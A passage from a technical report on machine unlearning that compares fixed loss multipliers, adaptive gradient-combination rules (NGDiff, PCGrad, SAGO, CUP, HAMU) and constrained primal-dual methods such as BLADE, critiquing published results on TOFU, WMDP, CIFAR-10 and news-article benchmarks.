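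Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) show in *LACUNA* how much the best multipliers can differ between models. They trained invented people's email addresses, phone numbers and other details into known weights of two OLMo models, so they could check whether unlearning changes the right weights. They then searched a grid of settings for each model separately, using invented people who were not in the final test. Of the three methods in the table, the second is GradDiff restricted to the weights that hold the details to be forgotten, and MemFlex changes only the parts of the model where the forget and retain gradients differ.

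| Method | Forget : retain, 1 billion weights | Forget : retain, 7 billion weights | Learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 3 : 0.01 | 3 : 0.5 | 0.0001 for both |
| Restricted GradDiff | 5 : 1 | 1 : 0.5 | 0.0001 and 0.00005 |
| MemFlex | 0.6 : 2 | 0.6 : 2 | 0.0003 and 0.0001 |

SimNPO's ratio fell from 300 to 6, and GradDiff's from 5 to 2. MemFlex kept the same ratio but needed a third of the learning rate. The models come from different generations of OLMo, so their size may not be the only cause of these changes.

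SimNPO's push on forgotten answers fades quickly, so a multiplier ratio of 300 is less extreme than it sounds. Let q be the typical probability the model gives each token of a forgotten answer. With Boglioni and colleagues' settings, the gradient with respect to the average log-probability per token is 1.64 when q is 1 and 0.0087 when q is 0.5. With the smaller model's multipliers, the push on forgotten answers starts at about 490 times the push on retained ones and falls to 2.6 times by the time q reaches 0.5. These ratios compare pushes on log-probabilities, and the effect on the weights also depends on how each weight affects those log-probabilities.

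Retain multipliers protect only what the retain set covers. After SimNPO, the larger model still reproduced every retained answer, but its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 25 to 31 points. The smaller model lost at most 3 points, although its retain multiplier was much lower.

### Earlier sweeps on images

Zhao and colleagues varied λ from 1 to 4 in their small experiment, which uses five CIFAR-10 classes.

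| λ on the retain set | Error on the retain set | Error on the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 80% |
| 2 | 0% | 56% |
| 3 | 0% | 23% |
| 4 | 0% | 30% |

They describe the lower forget-set error as a drawback of raising λ, but it may well be an improvement for privacy. Random guessing among five classes would give an error of 80%, and a retrained network should have a lower error because it still has 75 images from the same class as the forgotten ones. The table doesn't include a retrained network to check this against. The rise from 23% to 30% is probably noise, since it amounts to about two of the 25 images. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) is better designed to separate such noise from a real effect, with 100 settings per method and five random seeds for each.

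*Lightweight machine unlearning in neural network* (Chen, Wang and Huang, 2021) covered a much wider range. The network had to forget 600 handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. The loss is λ times the KL divergence from a reference model's predictions on the forget set, plus (1 − λ) times the cross-entropy loss on retained images. Chen, Wang and Huang trained the reference model on 6,000 of the retained images. To test forgetting, they added a small mark to the 600 digits before the original training and gave them all the same label. The network learned to give that label to any marked image, and should stop doing so if it forgets the digits.

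The experiment used λ values of 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. Accuracy clearly dropped at the two largest values and was stable at the others. The network gave marked images the planted label least often at 0.01, so larger multipliers reduced accuracy without improving forgetting. Training on retained images may itself help erase the mark, though the experiment doesn't test this.

The best value also has a larger effect than its size suggests, because the formula sums the KL divergence over the forget set. If the code also sums over all 600 digits at once, a λ of 0.01 puts a multiplier of 6 on the average divergence, compared with 0.99 on the task term. For CIFAR-10, the paper gives the chosen λ as 0.001 in its text but 0.01 in its list of settings, so anyone copying the method has to guess which to use.

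Small forget sets may need a larger privacy multiplier when a method adds up losses across all the data. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) tested different weights while forgetting 4 of the 200 classes in Tiny-ImageNet, or 2% of the data. When the forget term's weight was too low, the network still recognised the forgotten classes. The paper recommends equal weights as usually good enough, but this may not hold for other methods, whose loss terms may have different sizes before weighting.

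### Carrying a setting to another model or data set

Copying multipliers is common because repeating the search takes a lot of computation. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) runs a coarse search over each method's settings, reuses the chosen settings for the final test and then tunes only the learning rate, with five trials per method. It cites earlier work in which several methods needed much smaller learning rates on RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, than on a question-and-answer dataset.

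In Boglioni and colleagues' experiments, this shortcut would have worked for MemFlex, for which only the learning rate had to change among the settings in the table, but not for SimNPO, for which the learning rate stayed the same and the ratio of the multipliers changed 50-fold. A ratio that works for one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work for another, even with the same method and the same kind of data.

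Differences in set size are easier to correct. Suppose a designer is happy with λ = 1 in Zhao and colleagues' small experiment and moves to the larger one. Keeping the ratio between the average divergences at 19 requires λ = 19/399, or about 0.05. The gradients will still have different norms on the new data, so 0.05 is only a starting point for the search and could easily be wrong.

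## Setting the balance from the two gradients at each step

Fixed multipliers don't adjust when the gradients change during training, so several methods recompute the balance at every step from the lengths and directions of the two gradients. This requires calculating the gradients separately, but that adds little time. When Chen and colleagues tested unlearning on part of CIFAR-10, their method took 0.98 seconds per epoch, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary weighted sum.

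### Gradient conflict

As before, g₁ is the gradient of the task term and g₂ the gradient of the privacy term, and unlearning should lower both terms. The gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Their dot product g₁·g₂, the sum of the products of matching entries, is then negative, and a small gradient descent step on either term alone raises the other.

The sign is easy to get wrong, because forgetting usually means raising the forget loss. In gradient ascent the privacy term is minus the forget loss, so g₂ = −g_f, where g_f is the gradient of the forget loss. With g_f, a positive dot product indicates a conflict, because a step that lowers the retain loss also lowers the forget loss. Chen and colleagues use g_f, as does *Unlearning as multi-task optimization* (Bu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), but *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*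 (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses g₂. A cosine of 0.4 with g_f therefore describes the same conflict as a cosine of −0.4 with g₂.

A step can lower both terms even when their gradients conflict. For example, if a model has only two weights, with g₁ = (2, 1) and g₂ = (−8, 6), the dot product is −10, so the gradients conflict. A small step against g₁ + λg₂ lowers the task term if λ is below 0.5, and lowers the privacy term if λ is above 0.1. Any λ between those values lowers both, while a λ of 1 raises the task term.

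If c is the cosine of the angle between two conflicting gradients, the largest λ that works is 1/c² times the smallest. Xiao and colleagues measured an average cosine of −0.40 when they used an ordinary weighted sum to make a language model forget material about cyberattacks. At that value the largest workable λ is about six times the smallest, which leaves some room for error in choosing a fixed multiplier. At −0.9 it is only 1.2 times the smallest. The range is centred on the ratio of the gradient lengths, |g₁|/|g₂|, so it moves when that ratio changes, and a λ that worked at the start can later fall outside it.

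### Dividing by the gradient lengths

NGDiff, from Bu and colleagues, divides each gradient by its length before adding them:

step direction = −(g₁/|g₁| + g₂/|g₂|)

This is the same as setting λ to |g₁|/|g₂| at every step, which is in the middle of the workable range. For a small learning rate η, each term falls by η(1 + c) times the length of its gradient, so neither can rise. Both stay constant only if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The units of the two losses no longer matter, because multiplying the privacy term by 10 leaves the step unchanged.

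NGDiff has no multiplier for the user to set, and Bu and colleagues also choose the learning rate automatically. Every 10 steps, they measure the retain loss slightly ahead of and slightly behind the current weights, fit a parabola, and use the learning rate that reaches its lowest point. They leave out the forget loss because including it would lead to an infinitely large step.

*MUNBa* (Wu and Harandi) derives the same direction from game theory. It treats forgetting and preservation as two players who must agree on a step, where each player's gain is the dot product of the step with that player's gradient. The Nash bargaining solution is the step that maximises the product of the two gains. If the angle between the gradients is θ and the step is at an angle a from g₁, that product is proportional to cos a × cos(θ − a), which is largest when a is θ/2. The gradients' lengths only scale the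 product, so the best step always points halfway between the two gradients. MUNBa differs from NGDiff only in step size. Its combined vector always has length √2, while NGDiff's shrinks from 2 towards zero as the conflict gets worse.

Going halfway between the two gradients is still a choice about how much accuracy matters, and neither method lets the user change it. Dividing by length also removes a useful feature of some privacy terms. NPO's gradient shrinks as the model forgets, but dividing it by its own length keeps its size constant. With a single forgotten example, NPO and gradient ascent would then produce identical steps. A term that pulls the model toward the retrained model's output has the same problem, since its gradient should be small when the model is close to that target.

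Bu and colleagues tested NGDiff on TOFU with five language models. The table gives two scores for each, both measuring overlap with the original text. The first is for forgotten text, where lower is better, and the second is for retained answers, where higher is better. The fixed multipliers add up to 1.

| Model | Task multiplier 0.9 | Task multiplier 0.5 | NGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.03 / 0.31 | 0.02 / 0.75 |
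| Falcon-1B | 0.04 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.31 | 0.02 / 0.43 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.03 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.79 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.01 / 1.00 |

NGDiff gave the best balance on four of the models, and on Falcon-1B the fixed multiplier of 0.9 was about as good. Some of the advantage came from the automatic learning rate. With a hand-tuned rate, NGDiff's score for retained answers on Phi-1.5 fell from 0.75 to 0.61, still about twice the score with equal fixed multipliers.

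On a set of BBC news articles, NGDiff again did well with the two largest models but badly with the small ones. Phi-1.5's score on retained material fell from 0.372 to 0.001, compared with 0.277 for a fixed task multiplier of 0.9. Bu and colleagues write that NGDiff still performs well here, which is hard to reconcile with a score of almost zero. Phi-1.5 had memorised almost none of the articles before unlearning, with an overlap of 0.018, and a method that always applies full-strength updates seems a poor choice when there is so little to forget.

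MUNBa provides better evidence of how its method compares with retraining. After Wu and Harandi removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, their network classified 95.0% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 94.8% for the retrained network. Its test accuracy was 93.1%, about one percentage point below the retrained network's.

### Projection and sign-gating

PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients, comes from multi-task learning, where one model learns several tasks. Xiao and colleagues adapt it to give retention priority. When the gradients conflict, they remove the part of g₂ that opposes g₁:

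new g₂ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂/|g₁|²) × g₁

In the two-weight example, projection turns g₂ into (−4, 8), which is perpendicular to g₁, so to a first approximation following it doesn't change the task term. Adding g₁ back then lowers the task term. Bu and colleagues point out that this amounts to changing a multiplier. Here the combined gradient is 3g₁ + g₂, so projection raises the task multiplier from 1 to 3. Xiao and colleagues project each module of the network separately, so each can have a different multiplier.

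Their own method, SAGO, chooses separately for each weight. If the weight's entries in g₁ and g₂ have the same sign, SAGO uses the one from g₂, and if the signs differ it uses the one from g₁, so no weight moves against the retain gradient. In the example, the result is (2, 6). In a model with many weights, no single multiplier could produce the same step.

Xiao and colleagues argue that SAGO's step is always closer to the retain gradient's direction than PCGrad's, but there are exceptions. If the retain gradient g₁ is (3, 1) and the forget gradient g₂ is (1, 3), all the signs match, so SAGO discards g₁ and its step has a cosine of 0.6 with g₁. PCGrad adds the two gradients, and its step has a cosine of 0.89. In the cyberattack experiment, however, SAGO's average cosine with the retain gradient was 0.57, compared with 0.52 for PCGrad and 0.42 for the plain weighted sum.

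The user still sets a multiplier on each part of the step. Xiao and colleagues kept both at 1 by default and varied them between 0.1 and 1 where necessary to compare methods at similar levels of forgetting. One test used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, so the aim was to remove a subject rather than particular training examples. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions and 59.8% on MMLU. Gradient ascent lowered the biology score to about 25%, roughly the level of guessing, with the plain weighted sum, PCGrad and SAGO alike. MMLU fell to 25.1% with the plain sum, but only to 53.0% with PCGrad and 54.1% with SAGO, so nearly all the improvement came from projection. In the cybersecurity test, the plain sum kept MMLU at 55.6%, and PCGrad and SAGO added only three or four points.

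Projection changes nothing when the gradients don't conflict. In a TOFU experiment by Chen and colleagues, PCGrad and the plain weighted sum gave the same accuracy, 76.9% on retained answers and 48.5% on forgotten ones.

Khosrowshahli and colleagues use Jacobian descent, which stacks the two gradients as rows of a matrix (the Jacobian) and combines them with a fixed rule. Their rule, UPGrad, moves each gradient to the nearest direction that raises neither term, then averages the results. With two gradients, this means removing from each the part that opposes the other. The user chooses the reference distribution that predictions on the forget set should match, but doesn't choose a multiplier. But UPGrad doesn't divide the gradients by their lengths, so rescaling the privacy term still changes the balance.

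They compared UPGrad directly with a fixed weighted sum. After removing a random tenth of CIFAR-10, they averaged the gap to the retrained network over four measures. UPGrad reduced this average gap from 2.7 to 2.2 points with the held-out reference and from 3.2 to 2.5 with the uniform one. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which was around three points for some of the measures.

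The largest improvement, from 10.7 to 6.8 points, came when half the data was to be removed and the reference was uniform. In that test, the retrained network had a test accuracy of only 79.7%, compared with 84.8% for UPGrad's network and 92.5% for the network unlearned with fixed multipliers. Part of UPGrad's improvement therefore came from its network being less accurate, and so closer to the retrained one.

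### One setting for unlearning intensity

*Controllable Machine Unlearning via Gradient Pivoting* (Hwang and Lim, 2025) proposes CUP, which lets the user choose the balance. CUP computes the two most extreme directions that raise neither term. The first is perpendicular to g₂, so it lowers the task term without changing the privacy term. The second is perpendicular to g₁, so it lowers the privacy term without changing the task term. The user sets the "unlearning intensity" γ, which rotates the step from the first direction at γ = 0 to the second at γ = 1.

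Hwang and Lim build both directions from a weighted sum, but the sum's multipliers cancel out of the directions and affect only the size of the step. At γ = 0.5, the step points halfway between the two gradients, as in NGDiff and MUNBa.

The table applies each rule to the two-weight example. It gives each term's rate of change per unit of distance moved and the fixed λ that would produce the same direction at this step.

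| Rule | Task term | Privacy term | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal multipliers | +0.54 | −9.76 | 1 |
| CUP, γ = 1 | 0 | −8.94 | 0.50 |
| UPGrad | −0.40 | −8.00 | 0.37 |
| PCGrad, retention first | −0.54 | −7.59 | 0.33 |
| NGDiff, MUNBa, or CUP with γ = 0.5 | −1.18 | −5.26 | 0.22 |
| SAGO | −1.58 | −3.16 | 0.17 |
| CUP, γ = 0 | −2.00 | 0 | 0.10 |

All the adaptive rules set λ between 0.1 and 0.5, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give to forgetting. CUP's advantage is that its scale covers exactly the workable range at every step, so the user doesn't have to find that range first. In an image generator, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.5 gradually degraded the images of automobiles, the class being forgotten, while the other classes stayed recognisable.

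Hwang and Lim's claim that CUP can navigate the whole Pareto front doesn't follow from the method. If no step may raise either loss term, training can only reach models that are at least as good as the original on both, so it can't give up some accuracy for more privacy. In practice, accuracy can still fall because the steps have finite size and the gradients come from batches. After forgetting one CIFAR-10 class, CUP's networks classified 97.8% of the retain set correctly on average, compared with 100% for retrained networks.

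### HAMU and a required amount of forgetting

Chen and colleagues take a different approach in HAMU, short for hardness-aware multi-objective unlearning. The user says how much the forget loss must rise at each step, and HAMU finds the step that achieves this at the lowest cost in accuracy. Write g_r for the retain gradient (the same as g₁), g_f for the gradient of the forget loss, and Δw for the change in the weights. For small steps, the problem is to

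minimise g_r·Δw, subject to g_f·Δw ≥ Q and |Δw| ≤ R

The first expression is the approximate change in retain loss. Q is the required rise in forget loss, and R is the longest step allowed. A solution exists if Q is at most R|g_f|, the most that a step of length R can raise the forget loss.

Suppose first that the forgetting requirement isn't there. The best step goes straight down the retain gradient:

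Δw = −R × g_r/|g_r|

This direct update lowers the retain loss by R|g_r|. With κ = g_r·g_f, it changes the forget loss by −Rκ/|g_r|, which is at least Q when

κ ≤ κ₁ = −Q|g_r|/R

Below this threshold, ordinary training on the retain set already produces enough forgetting. Above it, the requirement takes effect, and the best step raises the forget loss by exactly Q. The part of the step along g_f must then have length Q/|g_f|. By Pythagoras, this leaves a length of √(R² − Q²/|g_f|²) for movement at right angles to g_f, and the best use of it is to reduce the retain loss. Let g_⊥ be the part of g_r perpendicular to g_f. The result is the rectified update:

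Δw = (Q/|g_f|²) × g_f − √(R² − Q²/|g_f|²) × g_⊥/|g_⊥|

It changes the retain loss by

κQ/|g_f|² − |g_⊥| × √(R² − Q²/|g_f|²), where |g_⊥| = √(|g_r|² − κ²/|g_f|²)

The first part is the cost of forgetting, and the second is the improvement from the rest of the step. As κ grows, the cost rises and g_⊥ gets shorter. Setting the whole expression to zero gives the second threshold:

κ₂ = √(|g_r|²|g_f|² − Q²|g_r|²/R²)

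When κ exceeds κ₂, no allowed step can meet the forgetting requirement without raising the retain loss. Chen and colleagues call κ the hardness of unlearning because, when the forget and retain sets are similar, their gradients are also similar and κ is large.

If both gradients have length 1, and if R = 1 and Q = 0.5, then κ₁ = −0.5 and κ₂ = √0.75 ≈ 0.87. The table shows the best step at several values of κ. The last column gives the λ that would produce the same direction in a weighted sum.

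| κ | Update | Change in forget loss | Change in retain loss | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | Direct | +0.80 | −1.00 | 0 |
| −0.5 | Direct | +0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0 | Rectified | +0.50 | −0.87 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | Rectified | +0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.87 | Rectified | +0.50 | 0.00 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | Rectified | +0.50 | +0.07 | 1.15 |

At κ = 0.9, the calculation gives 0.9 × 0.5 − √0.19 × √0.75 ≈ 0.07, so the retain loss has to rise. This result is sensitive to λ. With a λ of 1 instead of 1.15, a step of the same length would lower the retain loss by 0.22 but raise the forget loss by only 0.22. So some steps can still improve both losses past κ₂, but none of them can deliver as much forgetting as Q requires. Instead of stopping, the user could reduce Q to 0.2, for example, which would raise κ₂ to 0.98.

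In the experiments, Chen and colleagues limit both gradients to a length of 1 and set R to the length of an ordinary gradient step on the retain set. They usually set Q to half the learning rate, which matches the example above when both gradients are at the limit. They also divide Q among the network's layers, giving more to layers with larger gradients, and stop training when κ passes κ₂. A second version, HAMU-U, swaps the two goals by requiring the retain loss to fall by at least U and forgetting as much as possible within that limit. The user therefore sets Q or U, together with the learning rate.

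Q applies to each step, so after T steps the forget loss should have risen by at least TQ, provided that the small-step approximation holds. The method doesn't prevent the forget loss from rising past the retrained model's loss, and κ₂ only indicates when further forgetting would greatly reduce accuracy.

The results therefore depend heavily on the number of steps. When Chen and colleagues removed a whole CIFAR-10 class with batches of 2,048 images, the network still classified 58.8% of the forgotten images correctly, with 86.2% accuracy on the retain set. With batches of 128, which give many more steps per epoch, the figures were 0% and 72.7%. Chen and colleagues describe HAMU as relatively robust to batch size, but a user who kept Q fixed would have had very different results with these two batch sizes.

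### Harder cases and language models

To vary the difficulty, Chen and colleagues built CIFAR-10 forget sets from a mixture of one class and randomly chosen images. When the forget set was the entire class with no random images, both HAMU and the plain weighted sum improved both losses at once. When three quarters of the images were random, only HAMU noticeably improved one loss without harming the other. Gradient ascent hurt performance on the retain set, and SCRUB lowered the forget loss instead of raising it. The measured κ had a correlation of at least 0.986 with the share of random images.

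With a fully random forget set, HAMU failed too. The main version raised the retain loss, and HAMU-U didn't forget. Chen and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can separate the two losses when the sets are this similar. This limitation is serious because one person's photographs are more likely to resemble the rest of the training data than to form a class of their own. But a large rise in forget loss would also be the wrong goal here, since a retrained network would still classify most of the images in the forget set correctly.

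The language-model experiments used a version of TOFU with 400 questions and answers to forget and 3,600 to retain. In a harder version, the retain set also contained paraphrases of the 400 forgotten items, which raised the average κ by about half. HAMU improved both losses more than the plain weighted sum did in both versions. HAMU-U was supposed to lower the retain loss but raised it slightly because the steps were too large for the approximation, which a smaller learning rate fixed.

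Chen and colleagues also ran a TOFU comparison with AdamW. They measured how many tokens the model predicted correctly and how well a membership attack worked, where the ideal attack score is 0.5.

| Method | Retained answers | Forgotten answers | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92.4% | 90.7% | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| Plain weighted sum | 76.9% | 48.5% | 0.19 |
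| SCRUB | 87.8% | 56.2% | 0.22 |
| HAMU | 97.6% | 75.4% | 0.55 |
| HAMU-U | 93.1% | 66.3% | 0.20 |

HAMU forgot less than the other methods but had a good attack score, close to 0.5, and the highest accuracy on retained answers. Attack scores near 0.2 suggest over-unlearning. Gradient ascent also scored close to 0.5, but only because it destroyed the model. The comparison doesn't include a retrained model, so it isn't clear whether 75.4% is the right accuracy on forgotten answers. AdamW rescales the step for each weight after HAMU calculates it, so the guarantee on Q no longer strictly applies.

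### Would a tuned fixed multiplier do as well?

Research on multi-task learning gives some reason to doubt that adaptive rules are necessary. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin et al., 2022) found that simply adding the losses, with standard regularisation, did at least as well as more complicated methods. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin et al., 2022), discussed earlier for its result on convex losses, reached a similar conclusion about tuned fixed weights. Bu and colleagues cite the second paper as a reason for basing NGDiff on a weighted sum.

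These findings may not fully carry over to unlearning. Multi-task training is usually long and starts from scratch, while unlearning is short and starts from a model that already fits the retain set. The retain gradient can therefore start near zero, so the best λ may change more than in multi-task training. Some privacy terms also have no lower bound, unlike ordinary task losses. Experiments are needed to determine whether adaptive rules help, and the comparison is fair only if the fixed multipliers are well tuned.

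| Adaptive method | Fixed multipliers in the comparison |
|---|---|
| NGDiff | Task multipliers of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with a finer sweep on Phi-1.5 |
| PCGrad and SAGO | 1 by default, varied from 0.1 to 1 to match forgetting |
| MUNBa | 1 and 0.1 in the plots of gradient conflict, no plain weighted sum in the main results |
| UPGrad | One reported result for each reference distribution |
| CUP | Ten privacy multipliers from 0.0001 to 5, each at two learning rates |
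| HAMU | No sweep reported; SCRUB's multipliers copied from its published code |

Most of these searches are narrow. Kurmanji and colleagues used ratios for NegGrad+ that were far outside the range Xiao and colleagues tried. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the plain weighted sum reduced MMLU accuracy to the level of guessing, and a larger task multiplier might have prevented much of that damage. HAMU's comparison has a similar weakness because all the methods in each experiment shared one learning rate.

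CUP has the fairest test, because Hwang and Lim gave it and the weighted sum 20 settings each and reported the result closest to retraining for each method. Averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, CUP reached 91.7% test accuracy and misclassified 98.4% of the forgotten class, compared with 88.9% and 97.4% for the weighted sum and 94.9% and 100% for retraining. CUP also did better on hypervolume, a score for a whole set of outcomes. On images of house numbers, CUP came closer to retraining on average than the weighted sum did, but the results varied so much between classes that the difference is less convincing.

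Both methods were tried with ten settings, but the weighted sum's search was coarser. Its multipliers covered a 50,000-fold range, so with a typical conflict between the gradients, only one or two of them would have been workable at a given step, whereas every value of γ is workable by design. A second search around the best fixed multiplier might have closed some of the gap, but needing that search is a disadvantage, especially if it has to be repeated for each new model.

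Adaptive rules are therefore easier to justify by their convenience than by the best result they can reach. They can save a lot of searching when the gradient lengths are unknown or change quickly. But there is little evidence that they beat a well-tuned fixed multiplier, and NGDiff's results on the news articles show that they can do much worse. A fairer experiment would measure |g₁|/|g₂| during a short run, search finely among fixed multipliers near that ratio, and compare both approaches with a retrained model.

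## Replacing a multiplier with a limit on one loss

Choosing an acceptable loss of accuracy is usually easier than deciding how much accuracy should weigh against forgetting. If the original model has a retain loss of 0.40, a company might accept anything up to 0.50 and want as much forgetting as possible within that limit. Constrained unlearning formulates the problem this way, and an algorithm adjusts the multiplier during training. HAMU also imposes a requirement, but on each step rather than on the finished model.

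With a tolerance ε, the problem is to

minimise the privacy term, subject to retain loss ≤ ε

Papers on constrained unlearning often call the privacy term the "forget loss". This report still uses that name for the model's ordinary loss on the forget set, which rises as the model forgets.

### How the multiplier adjusts itself

Gradient descent can't enforce a limit directly, so the usual approach is to minimise the Lagrangian:

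privacy term + λ × (retain loss − ε)

For any fixed λ this is an ordinary weighted sum, because ε only shifts the total by a constant. The multiplier is now on the retain loss, so a larger λ protects accuracy more. What is new is a second rule, called the dual update, which changes λ after each step on the model's weights:

λ ← max(0, λ + ρ × (retain loss − ε))

λ rises while the retain loss is above the limit and falls while it is below, and ρ sets how fast. The table follows three updates with ε = 0.50, ρ = 1 and λ starting at 0. The last column uses a variant from *BLADE*, which multiplies every decrease by α = 0.1.

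| Retain loss | Excess over the limit | New λ | New λ with slower decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.48 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.298 |

By the third update the model is within the limit, but λ is still higher than it was after the first update because λ adds up past violations. If the retain loss stayed at 0.48, λ would take another 14 updates to reach zero under the ordinary rule and 149 with the slower decay.

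### The multiplier as a price

If training settles with the retain loss exactly at the limit, the final λ is the rate at which raising the limit improves forgetting. At that point the privacy term's gradient equals −λ times the retain loss's gradient, so a small change in the weights that raises the retain loss by 0.01 lowers the privacy term by 0.01λ.

In the one-weight case of the Forgetting Lagrangian, the leakage bound times the rise in retain loss was always 0.01. A limit of 0.20 on that rise gives a leakage bound of 0.05 and a λ of 0.25. Relaxing the limit to 0.21 lowers the bound by about 0.0024, close to the 0.0025 found by multiplying λ by the 0.01 increase. With a limit of 1.0, λ is only 0.01, and relaxing the limit by the same amount lowers the bound by about 0.0001, so a company would have little reason to give up more accuracy. A final λ of zero means that the limit made no difference,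 so relaxing it slightly would not lower the bound.

λ measures how much the privacy term would fall if the limit were loosened slightly, but that term may not measure privacy well. If it keeps falling after the model has passed the retrained model's behaviour, a high λ may only mean that a slightly looser limit would allow much more over-unlearning.

### Strong duality and its failure

Strong duality means that, for some value of λ, the lowest value of the Lagrangian equals the lowest privacy term achievable within the limit. The dual update then searches for that λ. Strong duality is guaranteed if both losses are convex and at least one allowed model has a retain loss strictly below ε.

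Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, meet the second condition by setting

ε = (1 + a) × the original model's retain loss

with a above zero, so that the original model is already inside the limit. For the first condition, they treat the losses as functions of the model's outputs, and cross-entropy is convex in the scores that the model gives each token. Gradient ascent, with its concave loss, would fail even this test.

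But training adjusts a neural network's weights, and its losses are not convex in them. Entesari and colleagues accept that strong duality may therefore fail, but argue that modern models are usually flexible enough for it to hold approximately. This is plausible for a large model but not guaranteed.

The earlier example with three models shows how adjusting λ during training can fail. A had a task loss of 0 and a leakage of 1, B had 0.6 on both, and C had a task loss of 1 and no leakage. With a limit of 0.7 on the task loss, B is the right choice. But when λ is below 1, C has the lowest Lagrangian, and λ rises because C exceeds the limit by 0.3. When λ is above 1, A has the lowest Lagrangian, and λ falls. Training would alternate between A and C, spending about 70% of its time on C. The average task loss would be 0.7, which meets the limit, but anyone who stopped the run at a random moment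 would probably get C, which exceeds it.

λ can oscillate even without this problem, because it reacts late. While the retain loss is too high λ builds up, and it stays high after the loss has recovered. By the time it has fallen, forgetting has resumed at full strength and the retain loss soon exceeds the limit again.

An augmented Lagrangian adds a squared penalty, which in *BLADE* applies only above the limit:

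(ρ/2) × (excess over the limit)²

In the three-model example, with λ at 0 and ρ at 20, the totals are 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.9 for C. B is now the lowest, and λ stays at 0 because B is within the limit. The penalty can therefore select outcomes that no weighted sum would. It also changes the multiplier on the retain loss within the step itself, because its gradient makes that multiplier λ + ρ × excess. But a large ρ is risky. When *BLADE* varied ρ on one benchmark, the model collapsed at ρ = 0.5.

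No method can settle if the limit is impossible to meet. Suppose the retain loss never gets below 0.55 and the limit is 0.50. With ρ = 1, λ rises by at least 0.05 at every update and reaches at least 50 after 1,000 updates. By then the privacy term has little effect, and plain gradient descent would be taking very large steps. A λ that keeps growing is a useful sign that the limit is too strict or that training can't bring the retain loss back down fast enough.

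### The primal-dual method on language models

Fully minimising the Lagrangian before each update of λ would take too much computation for a language model. Entesari and colleagues approximate this minimisation only once, by training with a fixed λ for the first few epochs. After that, they update the weights and then λ once per batch.

Their privacy term is computed from the scores that the model turns into probabilities. For each token of a forgotten answer, it is the squared gap between the highest score and the average score. The term is zero only when the model gives every token the same probability. A small gap still limits the model's confidence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a gap of 5, no token can have a probability above about 0.15%.

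In the tests, models had to forget a tenth of the invented authors in TOFU. The first number in the table is general utility. The second is a forgetting score that combines the probability of the forgotten answers, their overlap with the model's answers, and a comparison with wrong answers. Higher is better for both under the benchmark's scoring. RMU was one of the stronger alternatives.

| Model | Retrained | Primal-dual | RMU |
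|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.590 / 0.691 | 0.602 / 0.740 | 0.570 / 0.689 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.645 / 0.694 | 0.680 / 0.914 | 0.644 / 0.561 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.649 / 0.693 | 0.725 / 0.960 | 0.657 / 0.900 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 0.642 / 0.670 | 0.602 / 0.933 | 0.633 / 0.630 |

The primal-dual method kept utility high on the three Llama models while removing a great deal of what they were meant to forget. On all but the smallest, it forgot far more than retraining did. A language model acting as judge rated the fluency of its answers between 7.3 and 8.0 out of 10, compared with about 9.7 for retrained models. Entesari and colleagues attribute this to incoherent answers on the forget set. The limit protected accuracy as intended, but the problem included no criterion for how much forgetting was enough.

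Every alternative in these tests used a fixed, untuned multiplier of 1, so the comparison with weighted sums is weak. Even so, on a set of BBC news articles, that multiplier was sometimes enough to beat the primal-dual method. With a Llama 2 model of 13 billion weights, GradDiff scored 0.488 on retained knowledge (higher is better) and 0.287 on forgotten material (lower is better). The primal-dual method was slightly worse on both, at 0.452 and 0.289.

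With the 7-billion-parameter version, the primal-dual method's score on retained knowledge fell from 0.555 to 0.397. The method limits the average cross-entropy loss on retained text, but a model can get much worse at answering questions without a correspondingly large rise in that loss.

### BLADE and the slower decay

BLADE responds to the oscillation by making λ quick to rise and slow to fall. It also changes the order of work. Each round has three parts:

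1. Take three gradient steps on the retain set to repair damage from the previous round.
2. Take one smaller step on the augmented Lagrangian, using a fresh batch of retained text. The privacy term is the capped entropy described earlier, with the cap at 70% of the maximum.
3. Update λ.

Only small matrices added to the frozen model can change. In a model with 7 billion weights, they contain about 0.2% as many.

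Slow decay of λ makes the effective limit on the retain loss stricter than ε. Suppose the loss on successive batches is alternately 0.10 above and 0.10 below ε, with ρ = 1. After each pair of batches, the ordinary update leaves λ unchanged, but BLADE's update raises it by 0.09. For λ to hold steady, the total shortfall below ε must be ten times the total excess, so the average retain loss has to stay well under ε. The final λ then overstates how much a looser limit would improve forgetting, and the model may forget less than the limit would allow.

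*BLADE* compares its method with the primal-dual method on the news articles. The primal-dual method did better in the standard test, with a combined score of 0.577 against 0.544. But its score fell to 0.005 when there was four times as much text to forget, and to 0.02 after two deletion requests in a row. BLADE's score stayed between 0.523 and 0.552 in all these tests, including after four requests.

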